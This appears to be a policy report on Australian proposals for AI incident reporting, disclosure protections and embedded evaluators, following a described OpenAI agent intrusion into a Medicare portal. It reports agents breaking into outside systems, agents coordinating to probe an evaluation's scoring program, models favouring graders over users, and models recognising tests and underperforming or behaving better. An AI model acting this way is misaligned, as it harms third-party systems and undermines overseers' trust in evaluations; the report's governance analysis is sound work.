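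3. They may not pass it to a regulator to investigate or penalise the organisation for breaking a civil or regulatory law. Courts generally can't admit it as evidence against the organisation either.
4. Regulators keep their ordinary powers and can demand the same facts from the organisation themselves.

Parliament wrote this protection for organisations affected by an incident, which are usually its victims. It is uncertain whether a developer could rely on it when its own agent was the intruder. The Rapid Review's fourth recommendation, which would help to close that gap, is that the government explore protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for AI developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. The recommendation does not specify who would get the protection or what it would cover.

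The committee made a firmer proposal to protect information that frontier companies disclose. Piper Alderman described the version in the committee's October letter as covering information that a company discloses voluntarily about unauthorised activity. According to the firm's later account, the final report would extend the protection to information that companies are required to give certain authorities. Regulators could not use that information to apply penalties, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties where appropriate.

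Protecting incident reports makes sense even when they are compulsory, because a company can comply grudgingly by filing a vague report from which its lawyers have removed anything useful. Australia already accepts this reasoning for ransomware payments, where the law restricts how authorities can use the compulsory reports.

### Whether this amounts to immunity

On its face, the committee's version would not let a company escape punishment for breaking into a government server by reporting it. If the rule had applied in August, alongside a security duty that OpenAI had broken, the regulator could not have used OpenAI's report of the intrusion to impose a penalty. But Services Australia could have examined its own server, and the regulator could have questioned the staff who set up the research environment and ordered OpenAI to produce its logs. If this evidence showed that OpenAI had failed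 to contain the agent, the regulator could have imposed a penalty.

The objection is stronger when the company holds all the evidence. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so without OpenAI's email the regulator would not have known which logs to request. Everything it found later would derive in some way from the report. The law must specify whether regulators may use a protected report as a lead. If this is banned, the protection could be close to immunity, because the company could challenge almost every later piece of evidence as a product of its own disclosure. If regulators may use the report this way, the company would be little worse off than after an anonymous tip-off, but its lawyers may still advise it to say as little as possible.

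The committee's reference to independent investigation does not settle whether regulators may follow leads from a company's report, because a regulator could gather its own evidence in an investigation that the report prompted. Letting regulators follow these leads is the better choice for frontier companies, because they are large enough to bear the risk and the duty to report would already give them a reason to come forward. The protection should also cover the report and the company's own analysis of what went wrong, but not the logs, which existed before the report. If it covered the logs, a company could keep damaging records from being used by the regulator by attaching them to a disclosure.

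The protection should also have conditions. HeadTopics reports that companies making timely reports are expected to get some protection from penalties, which implies that companies reporting late would not. A company that lies in its report or hides part of the incident should also lose the protection. The regulator must always be able to use the report as proof that it arrived late. OpenAI's actual email would probably have come too late to qualify for protection under these conditions.

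### A working model in transport

Australia has run a similar system in transport for more than two decades. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents and near misses in aviation, shipping and rail under the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*. It does not regulate these industries. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, regulates aviation.

How quickly an event must be reported depends on how serious it is. If an aircraft goes missing or someone dies, the people responsible for reporting must contact the bureau as soon as reasonably practicable and follow up in writing within 72 hours. For less serious events, a written report within 72 hours is enough. Under a similar rule for AI, the Medicare intrusion would require an immediate phone call, while the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare could be reported in writing alone, unless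 the agents were still trying.

In aviation, several people can have a duty to report the same event, including the crew, the aircraft's operator and air traffic controllers. A person does not have to report if they reasonably believe someone else already has. A similar rule would suit AI agents, since either the developer or the server's owner may be first to notice an intrusion. Australia's current cyber laws place the duty almost entirely on the owner.

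The bureau also runs a confidential channel, REPCON, for people who fear the consequences of raising a safety concern. The bureau removes identifying details before passing the concern to the operator or regulator. REPCON does not accept reports of serious and imminent threats to life or of serious crime, which need a faster response. An equivalent for AI could take reports from a junior engineer who notices that agents keep testing the limits of their environment, even if no single event meets the legal definition of an incident.

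Investigators look for causes and do not apportion blame or determine liability. They can compel a person to give incriminating answers, but in most proceedings neither the answers nor evidence obtained from them can be used against that person. The bureau's final reports are also inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, though coroners can use them. These protections are stronger than those the committee proposed for AI companies. Transport workers are still not immune, because the police and the aviation regulator can gather their own evidence and bring their own cases.

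Legislators can keep an immunity narrow, as they have in aviation. A pilot who reports their own breach of the rules within ten days can avoid some regulatory penalties, but only once in five years, and not if the breach was deliberate or contributed to an accident.

The model fits the government's plan for two bodies fairly well. The AI Safety Institute could receive reports and study causes, as the transport bureau does, while the new regulator enforced the rules. The institute would need legal powers to do this, though, because without them it couldn't insist on seeing a company's logs. Transport investigators also have an advantage, because crashes are hard to hide and the wreckage is usually within reach. After an AI incident, the equivalent evidence is records on the developer's own computers, probably in another country.

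## The case for and against mandatory disclosure

A duty to disclose incidents can require a company to report in confidence to the government and the owner of the affected system, or to tell the public. In the Medicare case, the public announcement came two weeks after the email to Services Australia. A good argument for confidential reporting may not be enough to justify publication.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept a duty

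OpenAI and Anthropic told the Joint Select Committee in October that they were open to a disclosure law. OpenAI's Jason Kwon explained that the "representatives of society need to make more decisions" so that companies weren't making all of them, according to The Straits Times.

The two companies agreed to something fairly narrow. The hearing was about laws on data breaches by AI agents. Such a law would cover the Medicare intrusion, but perhaps not the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and certainly not a model that deceives its developer without breaking into anything.

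A company might want a rule like this for its own protection. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours and it had used them all, it could have pointed critics to the law. A rule also binds competitors. Both companies also need goodwill in Australia, where they have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres that still await approval. TimesLIVE reports that experts think the Medicare breach could make planning authorities pay more attention to "social licence", meaning whether a company benefits the community it operates in. Abigail Boyd, the Greens politician who chairs a New South Wales inquiry into data centres, wants the state to consider AI's social harms when it decides whether to approve them.

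Agreeing to a principle 12 days after a public scandal is also easier than agreeing to a bill. In August 2024 Kwon wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, to oppose SB 1047, which would have made developers report AI safety incidents within 72 hours. He argued that frontier AI needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, so he may not have objected to reporting itself, but the letter shows that OpenAI can favour regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill. Anthropic has a better record here because it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law.

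### What victims, regulators and the public would gain

The strongest reason for mandatory disclosure is that victims can repair their systems sooner, and a confidential report is enough for that. According to Information Age, OpenAI explained in its email that a model could get the server to run commands by sending them through the portal's public pages, without logging in. That information would help a security team fix the flaw, but it would also help a criminal exploit it. Other organisations that run the same software may also need a warning, which the government can give without naming the first victim.

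In Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), Rebecca Robertson, chief operating officer of the legal technology firm Quillio, argues that AI firms should first notify users or their lawyers directly, without involving the government. Her reason is that the damage falls on the business using the tool and its clients' data. She is right that direct notice would be faster, but a duty owed only to users would not have covered Services Australia, which was not using OpenAI's agent.

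Existing privacy law has a similar gap. The Australian National Audit Office examined how Services Australia manages clients' privacy and found that an organisation that loses people's Medicare numbers doesn't have to tell the agency that issued them. The auditors recommended that the government consider arrangements for timely notice. The privacy regulator agreed in principle, but pointed out that any new duty would have to specify who must notify and how serious a breach must be to require notice.

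Reports from several companies can also reveal patterns that no single company can see. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into outside systems within a few months. A reporting duty would not have revealed this in May, because the developers known to have searched their records found their cases only later. But once Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents in July, a regulator that had received early reports could have asked every developer to search its records, instead of leaving each to decide for itself. Australia already collects reports of near misses in aviation, health care and workplace safety, and Gleb Tsipursky argues in *AI near misses* that the same principle should apply to AI.

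The privacy regulator's data show that pooled reports can reveal trends but can easily go unused. OAIC (2026) announced in October that reported data breaches were still rising, including large-scale ones. The security firm Adaca used a freedom of information request to get data on almost 4,800 notices lodged since 2022. It found a 69 per cent increase in four years, though part of that could reflect better detection. The regulator's statistics dashboard had not changed since its launch the previous November, and its latest figures covered the first half of 2025. Frontier companies will file far fewer reports, so close reading of each one will matter more than the totals.

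Under a voluntary system, a company that discloses incidents can lose business to one that doesn't. A customer who has read about OpenAI's breaches and nothing about a rival's can't tell whether the rival is safer or has just disclosed less. Requiring every company to report reduces this disadvantage, and keeping the reports confidential reduces it further because customers never see them. Publishing the reports is unfair in a different way, because the company with the best monitoring finds the most incidents and looks the worst. Any public count of incidents would therefore need to include how much of its agents' activity each company had searched.

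Kwon's point about who decides is a better argument for publication. When an incident affects a third party, OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware, but OpenAI itself decides how soon that is. A duty to report incidents confidentially to government would give officials some say in that decision, but it would also let ministers hide their own failures. Australians know in detail how Services Australia handled the email because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the government tabled them, as Information Age reports.

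Publishing incidents may also affect whether people are willing to use AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that agents breaking out of test environments have damaged that trust. Publishing an incident would probably damage it further in the short run. But once people know that companies can keep incidents secret, they have little reason to be reassured when a company reports none.

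### When silence pays

A legal duty doesn't guarantee a report, because the company may expect to get away with hiding the incident. Take a company that cares only about money. Reporting costs it *R*, which includes lawyers, staff time and lost customers. If it says nothing, there is a probability *p* that somebody finds out, and then it pays a penalty *F*. Concealment costs *p* × *F* on average, so the company reports only if

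*R* < *p* × *F*

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A$8 million | 10% | A$50 million | A$5 million | Silence |
| Better detection | A$8 million | 20% | A$50 million | A$10 million | Reporting |
| Higher penalty | A$8 million | 10% | A$100 million | A$10 million | Reporting |
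| Cheaper reporting | A$3 million | 10% | A$50 million | A$5 million | Reporting |

Under the starting assumptions, the company saves A$3 million by not reporting. If only one assumption changes, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of detection rises above 16 per cent, the penalty rises above A$80 million or the cost of reporting falls below A$5 million. The actual penalty of A$16,500 for a missed critical infrastructure report would not change this company's decision even if detection were certain.

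Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting an incident. Suppose A$2 million of the A$8 million pays for lawyers and staff, and the other A$6 million is business the company loses when customers hear about the incident. A confidential report then costs A$2 million and a public one A$8 million, so the company would report only if the report were confidential. If the government names the company a few months later, most of the A$6 million becomes a cost of reporting again. Naming companies after serious incidents may still be right, but it requires better detection or higher penalties. Limited-use protection encourages reporting by lowering its legal cost.

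The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate. The Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A survey by Delinea found that only 12 per cent of Australian firms could detect in real time when AI tools reached data beyond their intended scope. The figure is a weak guide because Delinea sells security products and the survey was not about agents arriving from outside, but it gives no reason to think that detection is likely. Outside evaluators working inside the AI company could make detection more likely.

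Real companies also worry about being caught in a cover-up. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month a withheld attack was discovered. The study estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that one had happened. Companies seem to have withheld the more serious attacks, so secrecy alone does not explain the larger fall. The finding still suggests that without strong enforcement, a regulator would tend to hear about the least serious incidents.

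### Would companies stop looking?

A reporting duty may give a company a reason not to look for problems, because it can't report what it hasn't found. Jennifer Arlen, a US legal scholar, argued more generally in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a firm may do less internal policing if that policing makes the firm more likely to be punished.

The invented figures show how this could happen. A search of old agent logs costs A$2 million and has a 25 per cent chance of finding an incident that costs A$8 million to report. For a company that reports whatever it finds, the search costs A$4 million on average:

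2 + (0.25 × 8) = 4

Without the duty, the same search would have cost A$2 million. Not searching costs nothing, unless the law also requires companies to monitor their agents.

Whether that second duty makes searching cheaper than not looking depends on how the regulator enforces it. If the regulator can penalise poor monitoring only after an outsider has discovered an incident, the company faces an expected penalty of A$1.25 million (a 25 per cent chance of an incident, times a 10 per cent chance that anyone finds it, times a penalty of A$50 million), and not looking is still cheaper. If the regulator inspects the monitoring itself, with a 10 per cent chance of catching a company that does too little, the expected penalty is A$5 million and searching becomes cheaper. The security duty that the government proposed in November could support such inspections if the bill makes clear that the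 duty includes monitoring.

OpenAI's expensive record search in October shows that a company may search thoroughly without a legal duty to do so. But the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were already public by then, so OpenAI was better off finding more cases itself than having someone else find them. A company that nobody suspects has much less reason to spend the money.

### Too many reports

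Frontier companies run so many agent tasks that even rare misbehaviour adds up. If one run in a million went slightly wrong, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Services Australia's experience suggests that volume is a real problem. In internal briefings, the agency attributed longer processing times to an increase in reported privacy incidents.

The same agency also shows how a threshold can reduce a regulator's workload. Over the three years to June 2025, according to ANAO, it recorded 20,648 potential privacy incidents and confirmed 6,042. Staff had to examine all of the potential incidents, but only 144, or about one a week, were serious enough that the agency had to notify the privacy regulator.

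The Law Society of South Australia also supports a threshold for AI. In a submission to the Law Council of Australia, it argued that developers should report incidents even where no serious harm results, subject to a "materiality threshold", a clear timeframe and a designated channel. This combination is sensible because an AI agent's break-in can be important even when it does little damage. The remaining weakness is that the company decides which incidents meet the threshold, so a regulator would need to check a sample of those it decided not to report.

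### Secrets and security holes

Companies also have legitimate secrets, and a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. Both are good reasons to delay publication or leave out details, but weaker reasons to withhold a confidential report from a regulator. OpenAI's email described the flaw in the Medicare portal without revealing anything useful about how the company builds or trains its models. Companies can hold back more sensitive material, such as system logs, until an investigator asks for it.

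Confidential reporting could create a government database of unrepaired weaknesses that would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services, and agencies don't always control access to their systems well. In May 2025 Services Australia had five unresolved audit findings on access controls that affected Medicare and Centrelink, the welfare payments service. None concerned a store of incident reports, but they are a reason not to hold technical details for longer than necessary. Parliament should also state which parts of an AI incident report are exempt from freedom of information law, given Adaca's successful request for breach data.

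### Another country's form to fill in

OpenAI's 2024 complaint about a patchwork of laws has some merit. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. A frontier company already faces different definitions and deadlines in Europe and California, and will soon face New York's. A bill before the US Congress would also require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to The Straits Times.

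Writing one more report takes little effort for a company of this size. Most of the extra work is deciding, during an emergency, whether an event meets each country's definition. Australia could reduce that work by accepting a copy of a foreign report, as long as it names the affected Australian system and arrives on time. Piper Alderman notes that the Joint Select Committee wants alignment with international standards where appropriate. TimesLIVE raises the possibility of copying Australia's existing 72-hour rule, which many companies' lawyers already know.

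Aligning with foreign rules has a limit, though, because none of them would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. For that kind of incident, an Australian duty would produce a first report rather than a duplicate.

### Can the recipients use the reports?

A small agency, such as a state parks service, may have nobody who can act on a technical warning. Even at Services Australia, one of the largest federal agencies, OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and staff began to validate the weakness only after the weekend.

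Adaca's analysis suggests that the problem extends across government. It found that public bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the privacy regulator of a breach, compared with three days in 11 other industries. The comparison may be unreliable, because Adaca also found that only 38.4 per cent of breaches were notified within ten days in the first half of 2026. If that figure covers all sectors, it is hard to see how most of them could have averaged three days. Lambros Photios, Adaca's founder, accuses the public sector of imposing rules that it won't accept for itself. He is wrong about the law, since the scheme covers federal agencies, but his figures suggest that they have been slow to comply.

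None of this is a good reason to keep a victim uninformed. A central contact point could send specialists to an agency that needs help, but the November plan didn't include a budget for it. If the government introduces the duty without the staff, it will know about more incidents but won't necessarily fix them any faster.

### Evidence from older reporting duties

No country has had a broad AI incident reporting law for long enough to show whether it prevents harm. The best evidence comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been exposed. US states adopted these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could use complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states with and without one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity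 theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

This evidence modestly supports disclosure, and supports public disclosure more than confidential disclosure. The laws may work by prompting people to watch their bank accounts, or by making companies spend more on security to avoid sending embarrassing letters to customers. Fear of embarrassment could also motivate frontier companies, but only if their customers hear about incidents. Notifying victims would help in a different way, because the owner of a server can close the weakness that an agent used, which is a more complete remedy than watching a bank account. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because identity theft is a common crime with thousands of victims, while serious break-ins by AI agents are still few and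 the harm varies widely.

Confidential reporting has a discouraging precedent in American hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patient records with hospitals' internal incident reports, and estimated that staff had reported only 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't realised that the event was something to report. AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because agents leave detailed logs that software can search. But somebody still has to decide what the software should search for, and a vague legal definition of an incident would leave harmful events unreported, as happened in the hospitals.

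Public databases of AI incidents can't fill the gap. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,000 reports, several of which could concern the same event. The database depends heavily on news coverage. It is useful for studying failures the public has already noticed, such as a biased hiring tool or a car crash, but it would have had nothing on the Medicare intrusion until Albanese's announcement, 97 days after the event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the facts is unavoidable. A company's logs could settle many of those questions, but the editors of a public database have no power to demand them.

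The Australian evidence comes from Services Australia, the agency whose portal OpenAI's agent entered. The audit found that the agency had notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of those cases (71 per cent), it did so 50 or more days after becoming aware of the incident. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes delayed or downplayed disclosure as a general problem with the scheme. By this measure, OpenAI took 30 days without a legal duty to disclose, which was faster than Services Australia usually managed under a legal duty.

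That comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should. The 50 days include the time the agency spent deciding whether a breach was serious enough to report, for which the law allows 30 days. Some breaches also affected many people, whose records the agency had to examine. But the agency missed the 30-day limit for 123 of its 170 confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025.

The agency's performance improved, and it met the 30-day requirement in 2024–25, after an internal audit in 2023 had criticised the delays and while the national auditors were examining its work. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from that scrutiny, but the timing suggests that a regulator has to check compliance after Parliament sets a deadline. Frontier companies have more money and better technical staff than Services Australia, so they have less excuse for being slow, but they also have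 more to lose commercially from a report.

The audit also found that in 42 of 49 cases in 2024–25, Services Australia missed its own target of notifying the regulator within three business days of finishing an assessment. In 37 cases, the notice still arrived within ten business days. The longer delays in earlier years came mostly before the assessment was complete, as OpenAI's delay did, so a deadline has to cover the investigation as well as the notice.

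## Independent evaluation and evaluators inside the companies

An incident report contains only what a company has found and decided to pass on. Independent evaluation, in which people outside the developer's control test a model or review its safeguards, can show a regulator what the company missed. For example, the assurances OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Joint Select Committee in October relied on searches the companies had designed and run themselves. Outsiders can check such claims only if the company gives them enough access.

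### What each level of access reveals

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface, the same chatbot or paid connection that customers use. These tests can show whether a product gives dangerous advice or gets Australian law wrong, but they reveal much less about the underlying model. When a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Testers also can't reach unreleased models. The model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use only, so testing ChatGPT would not have uncovered it.

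A developer can also give evaluators a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The evaluators can then measure what the model could do if someone stole it, got past its filters or, as at OpenAI in June, ran it internally without all its protections.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, by telling it to attack a simulated corporate network. The full attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected one. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal when its task was to look up health spending. A test in which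 the model is told to attack can't predict how often agents will do that.

Training and incident records show what models have done. They include logs of agents' actions, alerts from monitoring systems, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in two staff from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first, and six days in total after two more visits.

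METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This explanation had to come from OpenAI's records.

The investigators could not read all of those records. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

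Reading a random sample of logs would not solve this problem, because serious incidents are rare. If a fraction *p* of runs involves an intrusion, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Evaluators who read 3,000 runs and find no intrusions can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Across a billion runs, that would still allow up to about a million intrusions.

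Evaluators therefore need software that searches for suspicious behaviour, and a way to check how well it works. They could plant fake intrusions in a copy of the logs. If they plant 50 and the company's search finds 40, the search catches about 80 per cent of intrusions. If the same search found eight real intrusions, the best estimate of the true number would be 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, which suggests that it missed about two. The estimate is reliable only if the fake intrusions are as hard to find as the real ones. Even so, a regulator would learn more from it than from a company's statement that it found no further cases.

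Checkpoints can also show how a bad tendency develops. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes earlier work with OpenAI that studied models at different points in reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the models could increasingly favour the preferences of the grader that scored their answers over the user's instructions. Testing only the finished model might have revealed this tendency, but would not have shown that training was making it stronger.

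Evaluators can't always tell from records why people did or didn't act, so they also need to speak to staff and see how the company uses its own models, which it may do long before releasing them. In the Medicare case, an evaluator could ask who read the first alert, whom they told and why nobody contacted the Australian government. Staff may still be guarded, especially if their manager chose them for the interview, so evaluators need to check what they say against the records.

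### The Australian AI Safety Institute

In Australia, evaluating models would fall largely to the AI Safety Institute, a small new body within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its goals are to test new models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks, and shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. It can't order a company to hand over a model, a document or a log.

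Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, became the institute's first head in May, according to ABC News (2026). At the time, the department said her team was still "working to establish" the institute. In his July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton announced that Professor Paul Salmon would lead its research on safety science. He said the team included people who had worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind, but did not give its size. A department official told the parliamentary inquiry that the institute had also hired Australians returning from Silicon Valley.

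When the government announced the institute, Ayres (2025) said it would publish research for industry, academics and the public. Much of the testing it lists so far was done jointly with other countries. Australian researchers have helped test general-purpose models, check how AI works in different languages, and assess whether agents leak data or enable fraud and cyberattacks. The institute is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee very capable AI systems. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

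Another project, with the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, studies the risks that arise when many agents interact. This work may prove more useful than it seemed in July. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt said researchers lacked good ways to understand and oversee what groups of agents do.

Charlton exaggerated when he described the institute as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". It was testing frontier models with technical partners, but it did not necessarily know what was happening inside the companies. He also argued that misbehaviour should be dealt with while it was "still confined to the testing lab", but by then the OpenAI agent had already entered the Medicare portal without the institute knowing.

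The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the institute's technical partners, was little better informed. Its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told the inquiry that the agency was learning about AI agents' escapes "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*.

Agreements with companies don't fill this gap. In April, the government and Anthropic signed an agreement to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the institute. Anthropic said this committed it to sharing findings on its models' abilities and risks and taking part in joint safety evaluations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) doesn't mention evaluations and states that it is not meant to have legal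 effect. If Anthropic declined to provide a model or the records of an incident, the institute could not compel it to do so. The government signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft later in April.

### How the UK institute compares

The UK's AI Security Institute is also a research body inside a government department, and it tests leading models before their public release. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, over 15 times the Australian institute's budget of about A$7.5 million. Its size lets it build simulated networks, such as the one it used for Mythos Preview, and run the same tests on one model after another.

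In May, Australia and the UK published an agreement to share information and expertise on AI risks and best practices for testing, and to carry out joint research. Australia can learn from the UK's larger institute this way without spending much. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) doesn't mention sharing access to unreleased models or the confidential results of company tests. Australia also has an agreement with Canada on cooperation between their institutes.

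The UK institute can't compel companies to cooperate either. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold the models back until the US government had reviewed them. The institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

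Access resumed at least partly in October, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name them all. He also admitted that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Australia would be in a weaker position in a similar dispute because its institute has less expertise to offer in return.

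### Promises and practice at the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of their safety controls.

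OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds, and selects the staff they can speak to |
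| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal from October |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

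According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code, training data, checkpoints and details of monitoring systems, and can speak to researchers. On paper, this is far more access than most outside testers get. But OpenAI decides much of what each team sees. An employee investigating a suspicious training run can usually check another log or ask another colleague, while an assessor whose access the company has approved in advance may have to ask permission first.

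Mother Jones concludes that the assessments are not truly independent because in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessor's team. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary agreement to the arrangement, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. This seems right, since the pilot could produce valuable findings but does not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised.

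The publication rules are better than the access rules. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. If an engineer tells Apollo about an ignored alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that information was missing.

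### What the committee proposes

The Joint Select Committee wants to make this kind of access a legal requirement. Its final report calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. The committee's October letter also proposed that the experts report any risks and incidents they find to the government, according to UA.News. This reporting would be the most important difference from OpenAI's pilot, because officials could hear about an incident without waiting for the company to confirm it or approve its publication.

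Embedded evaluators might have warned beforehand that experimental agents had live internet access without adequate monitoring. They might not have noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened, since OpenAI's own staff missed it for weeks and a small team studying something else could easily have missed it too. Once the security team had recorded the intrusion in August, an evaluator with access to incident records and a duty to report could have told Australia within days, whereas OpenAI took 30.

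Most frontier training takes place overseas, so the committee suggests that companies training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Companies would then not have to host a separate team for every country, and Australia could use expertise that it can't afford to build alone. However, the British experience in September shows that a partner institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to Australia, so the law would need to specify what happens in that case. It should also count a foreign evaluation only if Australian officials receive the findings, including any that concern Australian systems, because they would learn almost nothing from a certificate that the evaluation took place.

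The committee also wants companies that train models in Australia to give the Signals Directorate early access to them. Bradshaw said her agency could already use "the most advanced frontier models available", but only through a digital connection with the United States. Early access would give the agency time to find weaknesses in Australian systems before criminals could use the same model, and she suggested it could also recommend safety improvements to the developer.

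This is a good reason to test models early, but early access to a model doesn't reveal what its developer's agents have already done. The directorate could have spent weeks testing a copy of OpenAI's experimental model without learning about the Medicare intrusion, which was in the company's logs. The directorate is also an intelligence agency that carries out offensive cyber operations, so a developer may worry that it would keep any weakness it found secret for its own use. Giving the AI Safety Institute a role in the tests could reduce that concern but wouldn't remove it, because the two bodies already work together.

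### Yearly audits

Illinois instead requires frontier developers to undergo an annual audit. An auditor typically compares what a company does with a set of written requirements, while an embedded evaluator can investigate a problem that nobody anticipated. But an audit has a fixed date, which the company can't postpone when the timing is awkward, and it produces results that a regulator can compare from year to year.

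A yearly check is too slow to replace incident reporting. If auditors had visited OpenAI every January, they would have examined the June intrusion about seven months after it happened. An audit would be more useful for checking whether the company's monitoring and reporting work in practice. Auditors could take a sample of alerts and check how long staff took to read each one and whether the company reported those that met the legal definition of an incident.

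Other lawmakers have been more cautious. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the state's current law has no such requirement. In the European Union, companies that follow the code of practice generally bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is sensible for now, but it could leave the most unusual models with the least outside testing.

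### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators may learn little about how an AI system usually behaves if it can detect that it is being tested. The ADM+S Centre notes that in some experiments AI systems have detected this and underperformed. A dangerous model could then pass an evaluation that it should have failed.

In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it did. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, though nobody could say exactly how much.

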